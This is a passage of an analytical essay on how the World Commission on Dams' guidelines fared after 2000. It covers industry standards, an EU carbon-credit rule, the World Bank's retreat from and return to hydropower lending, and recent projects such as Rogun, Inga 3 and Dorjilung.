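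Judging the commission by its effect on norms raises two problems. First, it is hard to say what would count as failure, since even an angry rejection keeps people talking about the report. Advanced Science News, for example, treats negative responses as evidence of the commission's impact. Second, Dubash may be right about what such a commission can do, but the founders' mandate also called for internationally acceptable standards. The commission failed to meet that goal, because the governments that built most dams did not accept its guidelines.

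### The United Nations project

The commission dissolved after reporting. Its advisory forum agreed that the dialogue should continue, and the UN Environment Programme hosted the Dams and Development Project for several years. The project translated and distributed the report, supported national discussions and collected examples of good practice. A 13-member steering committee with varied interests oversaw it.

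The project's organisers made a particular effort to involve governments, to correct the commission's weakness with them. They also narrowed the subject, promoting decisions based on the core values and strategic priorities and omitting the guidelines that had divided the parties. Briscoe says the project later concluded, politely, that the guidelines were impractical, which had been the World Bank's position from the start. That is his reading, but the organisers had already conceded much of the point by leaving the guidelines out of the project's terms.

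This made participation easier but limited what it could achieve. A government could discuss public acceptance of dams without agreeing that displaced families must sign a contract before construction. The project had no money to lend for dams and could not make anyone follow the report, so any effect on investment depended on what governments and lenders did afterwards.

### The industry writes its own test

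The dam industry was slow to organise a response to the commission because most of its companies worked mainly within their own countries and for the state, according to *The Dam Industry, the World Commission on Dams and the HSAF Process* (Bosshard, 2010). When the commission did not produce the clear standard that many companies had wanted, the International Hydropower Association, the main trade body, began to write one.

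The association issued sustainability guidelines in 2004 and a first method for scoring projects in 2006. In 2007 it set up the Hydropower Sustainability Assessment Forum to produce a version that others would endorse. Its members included the governments of China, Iceland, Norway and Zambia, campaign groups such as Oxfam and WWF, and banks that followed the Equator Principles, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–17 June 2011* (2011). Germany and the World Bank were observers. The association launched the resulting Hydropower Sustainability Assessment Protocol in 2011.

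The protocol is a scorecard rather than a minimum standard. If a dam does well on safety, finance and water quality but badly on resettlement, the scorecard shows all four results, and readers decide what to do about the bad one. Under a binding minimum for resettlement, the dam would fail regardless of its other scores.

Bosshard mainly objected that the industry wanted the predictability that comes from certifying dams but would not accept binding minimum standards that created new obligations. He added in *The HSAF process* that the forum's approach fell behind existing standards, including the World Bank's safeguard rules and the Equator Principles. Campaigners also complained about who had written the approach. According to River Resource Hub's *Hydro Industry Seeks to Weaken Standards*, the forum began consulting only halfway through its work and did not translate key documents for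 affected people. River Resource Hub's *Holding the Dam Industry to Account* says that neither dam-affected people nor civil society groups from the global South took part in or supported the launch.

The industry replied that the commission had not produced a tool that people building or running a dam could use, and that the industry's own protocol built on the commission's findings and filled this gap. The forum also assumed that companies would use a tool more widely if the industry led and owned it. This argument is reasonable, because a strict standard protects nobody if no developer adopts it, and by 2010 no dam-building government had accepted the commission's guidelines. But it also means the protocol should be judged by how many projects used it and whether poor scores led to changes in those projects.

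Early uptake was modest. Water Power Magazine reported that ten organisations had agreed to apply the protocol to at least one project each. The report appeared during a €1.2 million programme that the European Commission and the association funded equally between 2010 and 2013. The ten included Itaipu Binacional, Sarawak Energy, the Brazilian builder Odebrecht, and utilities such as Hydro Tasmania, Manitoba Hydro and Norway's Statkraft. Even if all ten kept their word, this guaranteed only about ten assessments. In 2020 Schulz judged that the protocol had "found limited application to date". Companies also choose which projects to submit, so good scores are weak evidence about the dams that nobody assessed.

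In 2021 the protocol's governing council introduced a successor, the Hydropower Sustainability Standard, under which a project must meet minimum requirements to earn a certificate. This answers only part of Bosshard's objection. A project can now fail, but a developer can still build a dam without applying for a certificate.

### A condition in European law

The report did enter binding law, through the European Union's climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project that reduced emissions in a developing country could earn carbon credits. European companies could buy these credits and count them towards their obligations in the EU's emissions trading system.

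Directive 2004/101/EC, which allowed this, required member states approving hydropower plants with a capacity above 20 megawatts to ensure that the developers would respect relevant international criteria and guidelines, and it named those in the dam commission's report. Briscoe mentions the rule only in passing, quoting a 2006 statement about it by Achim Steiner, the commission's former secretary-general, as an example of Steiner's continued lobbying for the guidelines. But Steiner was describing a law that had made the guidelines, which borrowing governments had refused, a condition of access to a European market.

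The rule reached developers the World Bank could not. A Chinese company could build a dam with Chinese money and still need a European government's approval to sell the dam's credits in the EU. But the only penalty for not complying was losing the credits. Suppose a dam earns $30 million a year from electricity and could earn another $3 million from credits. A developer who expects the required negotiations with villagers to cost more than $3 million a year can give up the credits and build anyway.

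Enforcement also depended on the member states. The directive did not say how to check whether a project respected the guidelines, so governments at first applied different tests. They later agreed on a common template for the compliance reports. These reports were still much weaker than the verified agreements with displaced families that the commission had wanted.

Carbon credits may even have encouraged dam building. By 2010 about 1,700 dams, mostly in China, had received credits or were applying for them, according to AlterNet, which described some of them as environmentally disastrous. That total covers the whole mechanism, including plants too small for the EU rule, so it can't be used to count the dams that passed the European test. But the policy that gave the guidelines legal force also gave developers a new source of income from dams.

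The rule mattered less as the market for credits shrank. From 2013 the EU accepted credits from newly registered projects only if the projects were in the least developed countries, and since 2021 its trading system has accepted no international credits. This change in climate policy removed the reason to comply with the rule, so the guidelines' opponents did not have to defeat it. Putting a recommendation into law can protect it from a change of leadership at a lender, but only while developers want what the law controls.

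### In words, in rules and in practice

The commission won wide agreement, at least in words. Five years after the launch, River Resource Hub's *A Blue–Ribbon Report That Made a Difference* (2005) called the commission's recommendations the most important global benchmark for the dam industry and "a kind of soft law", and noted that numerous financial institutions had committed to considering them in future lending. But a lender could consider the recommendations and still approve the same projects as before.

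Far fewer institutions changed their rules. Germany's instruction to its aid agencies and the EU directive were the clearest cases, and the directive was still in force at the ten-year mark. The large development banks did not follow. McDonald-Wilmsen and Webber (2010) found that resettlement policies had improved little since the commission and some had weakened. One of their examples is the Asian Development Bank, whose managers had announced in Manila that they would comply.

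There is even less evidence of change in practice. In Vietnam, a comparison of the older Hoa Binh dam with Son La, under construction from 2005, suggested that better resettlement policies may have brought only limited improvements for communities. In Nepal, long and often lively discussions had not changed how officials planned dams. Both studies appeared in the special issue that Moore and colleagues edited in 2010. The editors also cited successful negotiations, such as those over water and dam licences in the Klamath basin in the United States, as proof that the commission's approach could work. But the Klamath talks concerned existing dams, several of which the parties were considering removing, so they provide little evidence of whether lenders had changed their terms for financing new ones.

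## 2003 to 2013: why the World Bank returned to lending for dams

In its 2003 water strategy, the World Bank refused the dam commission's guidelines and committed to financing large dams again. Its hydropower lending had fallen to almost nothing in 1999 but reached nearly $1.8 billion a year by fiscal 2011.

### How much the Bank lent

No single source covers the whole period. The official figures come from the World Bank staff paper *Directions in Hydropower* (2009). Bosshard gave totals for the 1990s in a trade magazine and added later years in River Resource Hub's *New Directions in Hydropower?* and International Rivers' *Is the World Bank Pulling out of Large Dams?* (2009). The last figures come from an analysis by the news publisher BNA that appears in River Resource Hub's *Development Banks Step Up Lending for Hydropower, Sustainability Remains Focus*. The Bank's fiscal year runs from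 July to June, so fiscal 2008 ended in June 2008.

| Years | Hydropower approvals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–95 | almost $2 billion for 13 projects (about $330 million a year) | Bosshard |
| 1999 | none | River Resource Hub |
| 1999–2002 | under $600 million for six projects (under $150 million a year) | Bosshard |
| 2002–04 | under $250 million a year | World Bank |
| 2005–07 | $500 million a year | World Bank |
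| 2008 | over $1 billion | World Bank |
| 2009 | $177 million, counting only projects above 10 megawatts | International Rivers |
| 2011 | almost $1.8 billion | River Resource Hub |
| 2012 | $955 million | River Resource Hub |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. The official ones cover the whole World Bank Group, including the IFC, purchases of carbon credits, and guarantees, which are promises to repay other lenders if something goes wrong. That made little difference before 2003, when the World Bank's own loans and credits were 99 per cent of the Group's support for hydropower. From 2003 to 2008 they were only 58 per cent. The Group approved $3.2 billion for hydropower in those six years, so the World Bank's own lending averaged:

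0.58 × $3.2 billion ÷ 6 = about $310 million a year

This is slightly less than Bosshard's average for 1990 to 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. Much of the "return" by 2008 therefore came from guarantees and IFC investments that had barely existed in the earlier period.

The kind of project had also changed. Run-of-river plants, which store little water, made up 48 per cent of the active portfolio by value, and repairs to existing plants made up another 24 per cent. Bosshard, who opposed the Bank's return to lending for dams, conceded that Nam Theun 2 in Laos was the only new project that displaced a large number of people.

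The early 1990s figure is uncertain too. Around 1998 the journalist Suzanne Moxon reported that hydropower had fallen during the decade from 3.4 to 2.5 per cent of the roughly $20 billion the Bank lent each year. That would be a fall from $680 million to $500 million a year, well above Bosshard's average. Both writers report that lending fell, but neither explains what counts as hydropower lending, so their figures may differ because they treated projects with several purposes differently.

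Published figures for World Bank hydropower lending in 2003 differ by a factor of almost nine. *Controversy continues*, by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the Bank, gives $23 million for projects above 10 megawatts. Bosshard gives about $200 million for all hydropower, and BNA's statement that the 2012 figure was five times the 2003 figure implies $191 million. Small plants cannot explain the whole gap, because the Bank's own list for 2003 includes $145 million for one large project, the Yixing pumped-storage plant in China. Such a plant pumps water uphill when power is cheap and releases it when demand is high, so it uses more electricity than it produces. If the lower count left out Yixing for that reason, about $55 million would remain, of which $23 million could plausibly have gone to large conventional plants. This is a guess, but $23 million cannot be the total for all hydropower.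 By 2008, lending had grown about fivefold from the higher figure, or more than fortyfold from the lower one.

The drop in 2009 is also less clear than it looks. BNA reported that hydropower financing "more than doubled" between fiscal 2009 and 2011, to $1.74 billion. It would have risen almost tenfold from the $177 million that International Rivers counted for 2009, so BNA must have counted much more that year. The timing of approvals also affects the total. The Bank approved another $85 million for the Felou project on the Senegal River soon after fiscal 2009 closed, and approving it a few weeks earlier would have raised the International Rivers figure by almost half.

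### Lending fell before the commission reported

The dam commission reported in November 2000, more than a year after the Bank's hydropower lending reached its low, so its recommendations cannot have caused the fall, although the wait for them may have kept lending low for longer. The decline began before the commission existed. According to AlterNet, the Bank was financing only four dams a year by the mid-1990s, counting those for irrigation and water supply.

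Infrastructure's overall share of the Bank's lending also fell. It was 41 per cent over four and a half decades, but just under a third in the last five years of that period, according to the World Bank's *The evolution of Bank lending for infrastructure*, a background paper from the early 1990s. Some of the fall in dam lending therefore probably reflects a general move away from large public works.

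Lending began to recover soon after the commission's report. In December 2001 the Bank's board approved support for the Bujagali dam in Uganda, and several board members praised the managers for taking on such a risky project. The new strategy followed in February 2003, 27 months after the report. In fiscal 2006, five years after the report, the Group was approving about $500 million a year. In fiscal 2011, ten years after it, approvals peaked at $1.8 billion. There is no sign at either date that the commission had reduced the Bank's lending. The totals do not show whether the Bank's terms had improved, as the commissioners wanted.

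### "High risk, high reward"

In July 2001 an internal World Bank task force reported that some borrowers thought the Bank would rather do no project than risk criticism. The Bank's *Water Resources Sector Strategy* (2003) was partly an answer to this complaint. Until then, staff had worried a great deal about the risks to the Bank itself. The strategy's main messages included a new "business model" for "high-risk/high-reward" infrastructure, under which managers would give more weight to the risks and rewards for people in developing countries.

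According to the World Bank's strategy, economic growth could not take off without a minimum stock of dams, canals and similar works. Supporting them was risky, mostly for the Bank's reputation. The Bank promised one of these high-reward, high-risk projects a year and wanted senior managers involved from the start, so that the institution as a whole would decide whether to take part and how to handle the risks.

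The "high-risk, high-reward" category became looser as staff applied it. The World Bank's 2010 progress report, *Sustaining Water for All in a Changing Climate*, acknowledges that "high risk" could mean a project in the most serious environmental class or just one that triggered a safeguard policy. "High reward" could mean that a project was large or only that it was innovative. On this basis, staff counted an irrigation scheme in Ethiopia and flood tunnels in Argentina alongside the Bujagali and Nam Theun 2 dams. The broad definitions made the promise of one such project a year easier to keep.

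Critics thought the Bank was taking risks with other people's lives. Patrick McCully's *World Bank takes low road on water policy* (2003) argued that the Bank should leave the water sector rather than follow the strategy, except to repair existing works and reduce their harm. Bosshard used Bujagali as his example. Soon after the 2001 approval, the Inspection Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its safeguard policies, and an independent review found that the power contract would make Uganda overpay by $20 million a year. The Bank suspended the project during a corruption investigation, and the American developer, AES, withdrew in August 2003.

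*Directions in Hydropower* came next. It proposed that the Group finance more dams directly and also pay for the planning, river data and regulation that would make later dams possible. It listed more than $2 billion in possible projects. It also described hydropower as risky and sometimes controversial, and attributed the retreat of the 1990s largely to badly managed environmental risks and to resettlement schemes that only compensated people for land. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the Bank's, so it is better evidence of what the water staff wanted than of a decision by the board.

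By 2013 the World Bank's leadership was committed to hydropower. Rachel Kyte, the vice-president for sustainable development, said that leaving hydropower had been "the wrong message" and added, "We are back", in The Tico Times' *World Bank turns to hydropower to square development with climate change* (2013). Briscoe had ended a talk in Beijing with almost the same words in October 2004, according to his slides for the World Bank's *Hydropower and Sustainable Development* (2004). The Bank then had only 19 active hydropower projects, a portfolio Briscoe called small.

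In July 2013 the Bank adopted an energy strategy that limited support for coal to "rare circumstances" and proposed more lending for large hydropower, according to River Resource Hub's *World Bank Returns to Big Dams*. By then its managers were seeking money from rich countries for "transformational" projects in Congo, Zambia and Nepal, according to the South China Morning Post's *World Bank U-turn brings hydropower in from cold*.

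### Testing the explanations

Borrowing governments had wanted dams throughout the 1990s, so demand alone cannot explain why the Bank changed course in 2003. By then, they were pressing harder for dams on the Bank's board. The board endorsed the 2003 strategy unanimously, and several countries asked managers to support at least two high-risk projects in each of the Bank's six regions. If opposing the commission's guidelines had taught borrowing governments to act together, as Briscoe thought and the Manila meeting suggests, the commission itself helped bring about the return to dam lending.

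The countries that put pressure on the board did not always want the Bank's money for their own dams. Briscoe quoted a Brazilian governor who complained that the Bank demanded the same checks for a ten-metre dam as for Itaipu, one of the world's largest. Middle-income countries could usually borrow elsewhere, while the poorest countries had fewer alternatives. Hydropower lending by the arm of the Bank that mainly serves middle-income countries fell in absolute terms between 2003 and 2008.

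The World Bank gave the withdrawal of private investors as one reason for its Infrastructure Action Plan of 2003. During the 1990s many officials had expected private companies to take over the building of power plants, but by 2004 Enron was bankrupt and the share price of AES, the developer of the Bujagali dam, had fallen from about $71 to $1.44. This explanation fits the timing of the Bank's return to dams well, and it also fits the breadth of the recovery. The World Bank Group's annual commitments for water of all kinds rose from $1.8 billion to $6.2 billion between fiscal 2003 and 2009. About three-quarters of the money went to water supply and sanitation, which suggests that dams were part of a much wider return to infrastructure.

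The rise in oil prices can't have caused the Bank's original decision, because oil was still at roughly $30 a barrel when the Bank adopted its strategy and did not pass $140 until 2008. But higher prices probably helped managers to justify larger approvals later. Bank staff estimated that each $10 increase in the price of a barrel reduced GDP by 1.47 per cent in countries with incomes below $300 a head. A dam offered some protection against these increases in countries that burned imported oil to make electricity.

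The 2003 strategy justified dams mainly as a way to support growth and water supply, and carbon finance provided only 5 per cent of the World Bank Group's hydropower support over the next six years. The climate argument became important later. Bank staff calculated that raising hydropower's share of India's power from 24 to 35 per cent would avoid 138 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, assuming India would otherwise burn coal. They also admitted that scientists could not yet reliably predict how much methane a reservoir would release.

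Concern about the climate did not automatically favour dams either. In fiscal 2009, the year in which International Rivers recorded the fall to $177 million, the Bank's support for energy efficiency and other renewable sources rose above $3 billion. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Large hydropower*, the Bank called hydropower of any size renewable but had stopped counting medium and large dams as renewable in its reporting. By 2013 the climate case for dams was much stronger, because the Bank had mostly given up coal and had fewer large power plants left to finance.

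Critics argued in River Resource Hub's *The World Bank is Bringing Back Big, Bad Dams* that the Bank was following a trend set by financiers from China and Brazil. This is plausible for 2013, since Briscoe estimated that by 2010 China was financing more than 200 major dams around the world and the World Bank fewer than five. It is less plausible for the Bank's 2003 decision, because most of China's overseas dam finance came later. The earlier competition came from borrowers' own budgets. Briscoe told Moxon in the late 1990s that countries seemed to be paying for controversial projects themselves and bringing the Bank those that Western governments would find easier to accept.

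Competition could also have affected the Bank's terms. Zachary Hurwitz, a campaigner at International Rivers, told BNA that the Bank could not set too strong standards because it did not want to lose its finance partners. This is his interpretation of the Bank's motives, and he did not name a project where it had weakened its terms for this reason.

The last explanation is that the Bank and its staff have an incentive to lend. In 1992 an internal review led by Willi Wapenhans, a Bank vice-president, criticised an "approval culture" in which staff put getting new loans approved ahead of results. Bosshard added that borrowers must repay the Bank even if a dam fails, so the Bank can be careless about risk. But this incentive existed throughout the 1990s, when dam lending was falling. A manager who wants to approve a lot of loans has good reason to avoid dams, which take years and attract complaints.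 Briscoe told Moxon that managers usually reacted to a dam by asking whether they could do something else.

The promise of one high-risk project a year probably made dams less risky for managers' careers, because senior managers would share the blame. That helps explain how the Bank carried out its decision, but not why the Bank made it. In 2010 Briscoe was still complaining that the Bank had not changed its internal incentives and that staff had mostly returned to uncontroversial infrastructure.

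Other lenders' records also suggest that the World Bank's staff were not the only reason it returned to dams. The Inter-American Development Bank's support for hydropower began to recover between 2000 and 2005, when it reached $950 million, the highest since 1993. The Asian Development Bank's lending dipped in the early 2000s but had generally returned to its 1990 level by about 2013. These lenders had different staff and presidents but moved in the same direction, so shared pressures, especially from borrowers and from the loss of private money, were probably the main cause. Climate policy and Chinese competition then helped to sustain the return.

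### What one lender's withdrawal can do

BNA put the World Bank's usual share of the world's hydropower finance at 2 to 5 per cent, and Gies (2014), in *Dam revival despite risks*, put it at 2 per cent. Suppose a lender supplies 4 per cent of an industry's finance and cuts its lending by three-quarters. The direct loss is:

4% × 3/4 = 3%

The industry loses only 3 per cent of its finance if nobody replaces this money, and 1.5 per cent if other lenders replace half.

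The effect is larger when other lenders will not lend without the first. If each dollar from the first lender brings in two dollars that would otherwise stay out of the industry, the loss rises from 3 to 9 per cent. This can happen when private banks need a guarantee against political risk, or when they rely on a development bank to check a project's social and environmental plans. At Nam Theun 2, the Bank Group offered a $20 million grant and up to $250 million in guarantees towards a package of about $1.4 billion. Others supplied roughly four dollars for every one from the Group. But not all of that money depended on the Bank, and some might have gone to a different dam.

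In a 2007 study for the Bank, Gian Casartelli described a "domino effect" during the retreat of the 1990s. According to him, most people in the industry agreed that the development banks' low interest in hydropower had reduced first trade finance from individual governments and then work for manufacturers, contractors and consultants. These companies wanted the Bank to resume lending, so they had reason to stress the Bank's importance. Casartelli made an exception for a few countries, including China, where builders had state financial backing.

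The Ilisu dam on the Tigris in south-eastern Turkey shows what replacement finance can do. A first attempt to fund it with European export credits collapsed after the British builder Balfour Beatty left in 2001. In 2007 the export credit agencies of Germany, Austria and Switzerland agreed to insure their companies' work on a second attempt. They attached about 150 conditions and appointed independent experts to check compliance. The conditions covered resettlement, the environment and the ancient town of Hasankeyf, much of which the reservoir would flood. Turkey failed to meet them, and the three agencies withdrew in July 2009.

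The campaigners had won a more complete withdrawal than most, but as at Sardar Sarovar, construction continued with other funding. The Turkish government used loans from Turkish banks, and the Austrian company Andritz still supplied the turbines. Turkey began filling the reservoir in July 2019, and the water covered most of old Hasankeyf. The agencies had stopped backing a dam that broke their terms, but their withdrawal also ended the European experts' checks on what happened to the displaced families.

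Uganda was in a weaker position than Turkey. After AES left Bujagali in 2003, Uganda did not quickly find an alternative, and the project went ahead only after the World Bank Group returned in 2007 with $360 million in loans and guarantees. At that time, the Bank could still delay a dam for years by refusing support. Uganda later borrowed from China Exim Bank for Isimba, so by then a refusal from the World Bank would have mattered less.

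### Did the retreat harm poor countries?

Briscoe argued that the Bank carefully recorded the harm its dams did but not the harm it did by refusing to build them. He pointed out that rich countries had developed most of their own hydropower and were now discouraging countries that had developed very little. He liked to compare Nepal with the United States, which by his figures had about the same hydropower potential but had built 70,000 megawatts to Nepal's 300. Small mountainous countries such as Nepal and Laos could sell power to larger neighbours, but in his view they depended wholly on outside money.

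He also disputed the idea that dams mainly benefit the rich. A Bank study of the Bhakra dam system in northern India found that landless labourers had gained proportionately more than landowners. Across India, 26 per cent of people in heavily irrigated districts were below the poverty line, compared with 69 per cent in districts with little irrigation. The comparison between districts is weak evidence, since irrigated districts may have had better soil or roads to begin with, and not all irrigation comes from dams.

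Briscoe's argument applies to some countries much more than others. If Brazil or India paid for its own dams, as he told Moxon was likely, the Bank's retreat deprived it of cheap credit but did not stop the dams. The harm would have fallen mainly on countries that had no other lender.

His critics answered that more dams would not necessarily have helped the poor in those countries. Bosshard pointed to Zambia, Zimbabwe and Ghana, which had already used much of their hydropower potential, with poor social and economic results. Critics of the proposed Inga 3 dam in the Democratic Republic of Congo objected that most of its power would go to South Africa and the rest to mining companies, although very few Congolese had electricity. The African Development Bank, which helped pay for the planning, replied that the dam would improve the business climate and promote regional trade.

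They also rejected the complaint that protecting people made dams too expensive for poor countries. According to Bosshard, the safeguard policies added $36 million to $56 million a year to the cost of all the Bank's projects, about a third of what its procurement and financial rules added. But his figures exclude the cost of delay, which was a large part of what borrowers and investors disliked.

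Both sides could be right about different dams. When a lender withdraws, a country can lose a valuable power plant while the families in the valley are spared a bad resettlement. To show that the retreat harmed the poor, Briscoe would have needed to identify dams that nobody else financed and show that poor people would have received the power or the income from selling it. His critics would have needed to show that those countries found a better source of electricity. Dye and Saklani (2025) argue in *Dams for development?* that the Bank has since added goals for sustainability and equity to its older approach to development without resolving the problems of participation and environmental harm.

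## Since 2014: whether dams are now financed under better rules

The World Bank's enthusiasm for large dams faded soon after 2013. In July 2016 it withdrew from Inga 3, a huge dam planned for the Congo River that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had championed. Campaigners reported in River Resource Hub's *Can the World Bank Lead by Example* that over the previous two years the Bank had, for the first time, invested more in solar power than in hydropower. They attributed the change to cheaper wind and solar power and to the Bank's embarrassment over its resettlement failures. Neither explanation involves the dam commission, which had reported sixteen years earlier.

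The World Bank returned to large dams in late 2024, when its board agreed that the Bank would lead the financing of Rogun in Tajikistan. Yale Environment 360's *World Bank Reverses Course to Back Mega Dams* reported that the Bank had supported only one new major hydropower project between 2014 and 2024, Nachtigal in Cameroon. It forecast that the board would approve five by mid-2025. That count of past projects must leave out Upper Trishuli-1 in Nepal, which two arms of the World Bank Group backed in those years, so the lull was probably less complete than the article suggests. Josh Klemm of International Rivers thought the new president, Ajay Banga, wanted to make a big impression early on. The Bank replied that its policy on hydropower had not changed.

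The overall totals don't show much of a surge. According to the World Bank's *Hydropower* page, the Group provided $19 billion for hydropower between 2002 and 2025. An earlier total, from the World Bank (2025) approach paper on hydropower, is $17 billion for 131 projects between 2002 and 2023. If both totals count the same things, the two years in between account for:

$19 billion − $17 billion = $2 billion, or $1 billion a year

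The average up to 2023 was about $770 million a year. But both totals are rounded, so the true figure for the last two years could be from $1 billion to $3 billion. Like the earlier totals, they don't show the terms of the loans.

### The present rules and the 2000 guidelines

In 2018 the World Bank began applying a new Environmental and Social Framework to its loans to governments; the IFC has its own standards for companies. The approach paper explains how the whole World Bank Group will choose hydropower projects until fiscal 2035. It doesn't mention the World Commission on Dams, and it carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the board's. The table compares the Group's current position with what the commissioners asked for.

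| Issue | Commission, 2000 | World Bank Group now |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Compare all options openly before choosing a dam, giving social and environmental factors the same weight as economic ones | The dam must be part of the country's least-cost electricity plan and fit its plans to cut emissions; the impact assessment covers alternatives |
| Consent | Indigenous peoples may refuse; other displaced people must reach an agreement | Indigenous peoples' consent if the project relocates them, harms their customary land or seriously affects their cultural heritage; consultation for others |
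| Resettlement | Legally enforceable agreements before bidding, with another check before the dam operates | Binding rules on resettlement; the Group promotes sharing a dam's benefits with local people |
| Downstream flows | Release enough water for ecosystems and livelihoods; no development bank money if a country will not negotiate in good faith over a shared river | Assess and reduce changes in flow; extra requirements for effects across borders |
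| Past harms | Settle claims from earlier dams before funding new ones | Not among the criteria for choosing projects; people can complain about projects the Group finances |

The largest change is on consent, which the Bank refused to require in 2003 but now requires from indigenous peoples in the cases that matter most for a dam. This fits Dubash's argument about norms, although the commission deserves only part of the credit. The rule may also achieve less than intended. In The Kathmandu Post's *Indigenous climate activist Pema Wangmo Lama on flood recovery* (2026), Lama said that safeguards for indigenous people near Nepal's hydropower projects rarely work in practice, though this is one activist's judgment about one country.

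The rules on considering alternatives to a dam are further from the commission's. Suppose a dam would supply electricity at 5 cents a unit but displace 20,000 people, while solar panels and batteries would supply it at 6 cents and displace almost nobody. A least-cost plan favours the dam unless the planners put a price on the displacement. The commissioners would have given the displacement the same weight as the extra cost. The Bank asks for an analysis of alternatives during the environmental and social assessment, but by then a government may already have chosen the dam.

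Timing is another weakness. The commissioners wanted agreements with displaced families in place before bidding, but a borrower can now promise in its commitment plan to finish some of the work later. The families then rely on the Bank to enforce those promises after it has signed, when it has less power to do so.

The Bank has not adopted any part of the commission's position on past harms. People harmed by a current project can take complaints to the Inspection Panel or, for IFC projects, to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, but this does not make a new loan depend on compensating families who lost their land to an older dam. The approach paper also leaves the management of shared rivers to a separate strategy.

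### Inga 3, Rogun and Dorjilung

The World Bank withdrew from Inga 3 over concerns about how the Congolese government was running the project. The African Development Bank stayed involved, but the dam was still not built. By June 2025 the World Bank was again paying for preparations, through a programme that includes $100 million for people living near the site. That is about 0.7 per cent of the dam's cost, which Yale Environment 360 put at more than $14 billion.

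Spending on residents before construction starts improves on the older practice of compensating people late or not at all. But the Bank has described its consultations there as groundwork for residents to benefit from the programme, which suggests that they had more say over the benefits than over whether to build the dam. A 2018 study in *Environmental Research Letters*, cited by Yale Environment 360, found a mix of wind, solar and some gas more cost-effective than Inga 3 in most scenarios. Of the dam's planned 11,000 megawatts, 5,000 would go to South Africa and 3,000 to mining companies. In International Rivers' *From Nam Theun 2 to Inga 3* (2026), campaigners said they would take their case against the dam to the Bank's annual meetings in Bangkok.

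Rogun is a much harder test of the safeguards because the Bank estimates that it will displace 50,000 to 60,000 people. Soviet planners began the project in 1976, and at 1,100 feet it would be the tallest dam in the world. Finishing it will cost $6.3 billion. In June 2026 the Bank's board approved a second phase of support, a $300 million grant. Casey's *World Bank approves Rogun hydropower plant financing* reports that the money will pay for construction and equipment, as well as resettlement, restoring livelihoods and better flood forecasting. The grant covers less than 5 per cent of the cost of finishing the dam. But the Bank also leads a group of eleven other lenders and donors that have approved or are considering support, so its terms could affect far more money than its own.

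Eugene Simonov, a campaigner who follows the project, told Yale Environment 360 that engineers had proposed a dam at least 115 feet lower that would have displaced up to 30,000 fewer people. He thinks officials rejected it for reasons of prestige. If his figures are right, the dam's height mattered more to the people in the valley than any later improvement in their compensation. The Bank expects the full dam to give 10 million people better access to electricity. That easily outweighs the harm to 60,000 people on a balance sheet, but the commissioners rejected the balance-sheet approach, and under theirs the Bank would first have asked what those people had agreed to.

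The Tajik government has promised to spend a share of the dam's revenue on vulnerable people across the country. That is fairer than leaving all the money with the power company, but it does not guarantee the displaced families a share. Simonov warns that Rogun will hold back summer water that farmers downstream in Afghanistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan need, so that Tajikistan can generate power in winter. Tajikistan plans to export electricity to Uzbekistan, but that would not compensate farmers there who lose irrigation water.

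Before the Bank approved any of this money for Rogun, campaigners wrote to it with concerns about Rogun, Inga and Nepal's Upper Arun dam. More than 100 groups signed the letter, *Urgent concerns regarding the Bank's continued support for major hydropower dams* (2024). According to Yale Environment 360, the Bank replied promptly but did not address the letter's points.

Dorjilung is a 1,125-megawatt project on the Kurichhu River in eastern Bhutan. The state-owned Druk Green Power Corporation holds 60 per cent of the project company and India's Tata Power holds 40 per cent. Energy Global gives the World Bank Group's contribution as $815 million, while the Bank announced in May 2026 that it had signed agreements for $515 million. The difference is exactly the IFC's $300 million loan, so the agreements probably covered only the money from the World Bank itself:

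$150 million grant + $150 million credit + $15 million loan + $200 million loan = $515 million

The World Bank Group expects its money for Dorjilung to attract about $900 million from private investors. Because the IFC is lending to the company alongside the World Bank, both sets of standards should apply, and residents should have two places to complain. Energy Global mentions better roads and support for livelihoods in two poor districts, but gives no figure for displaced people and reports no complaints. Dorjilung therefore provides little evidence either way on resettlement, but it does show that the Bank now uses its money less to pay for a whole dam than to persuade private investors to join.

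### Reforms added to older practice

Dye and Saklani see the Bank's reforms as layers added to older practice. They credit the reforms with better planning, impact assessment and mitigation, and with reducing some of the harm that dams do. But engineering and finance remained central to decisions, compensation was often inadequate, and local people had little power to change projects, though they could comment on them.

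Their clearest example is Rusumo Falls in Tanzania. Affected residents sat on resettlement committees that dealt with the project's managers and advised on compensation. The committees could pass on a family's complaint about the price of its land, but they had little power to challenge a government or change major decisions about money or construction. In Nepal, the IFC's discussions and training on sustainable hydropower focused on officials, companies and donors, and often left out important local groups.

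Dye and Saklani explain this partly by divisions inside the Bank. Finance staff have lending targets, engineers prefer large infrastructure, and other staff argue for social and environmental protection. A new safeguard can therefore strengthen one group without changing what the others want. This explains the mixed record better than the claim that the safeguards are just public relations, because it allows for real improvements in some parts of a project and none in others.

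Their evidence is mostly historical. They trace the Bank's policy over several decades and illustrate it with cases from Africa and South Asia. Their published summary does not explain how they chose the cases or give measurements to support the claim that harm has fallen. The method suits the study of how an institution makes decisions, but it cannot show how much better off a displaced family is under the new rules. That would require comparing similar families at dams approved before and after the reforms.

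Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the 2018 framework. The closest is a study of 57 hydropower projects by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. The approach paper cites it to claim that hydropower was the Bank Group's best-performing renewable technology and complied strongly with environmental and social rules. But the study covers 2000 to 2017, before the framework took effect, and complying with a rule does not guarantee a good outcome for the people it protects.

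Nam Theun 2 in Laos illustrates the difference. The Bank presented it as a model, with livelihood programmes and an external panel of experts. According to Devex's *In Laos, a World Bank model dam*, by 2012, two years after the dam opened, the panel's reports on livelihoods were becoming more negative, and a critic who had assessed the social plan called the forestry scheme, a main source of promised income, "an unmitigated disaster". An evaluation that ended when the dam opened would have missed this. Any verdict on Rogun will have to wait for the same reason, as the dam should be finished in 2033 and its reservoir full in 2039.

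### The flood on the Trishuli

On 26 August 2026 part of a glacier and its bedrock collapsed in the Himalayas and fell about 4,000 feet into a river valley. The ice and rock became a flood that swept down Nepal's Trishuli River. By early October the authorities had counted 1,455 dead and 5,285 missing, according to IANS's *World Bank cuts Nepal growth forecast as floods disrupt economy* (2026). The flood hit twelve hydropower projects, five of them under construction.

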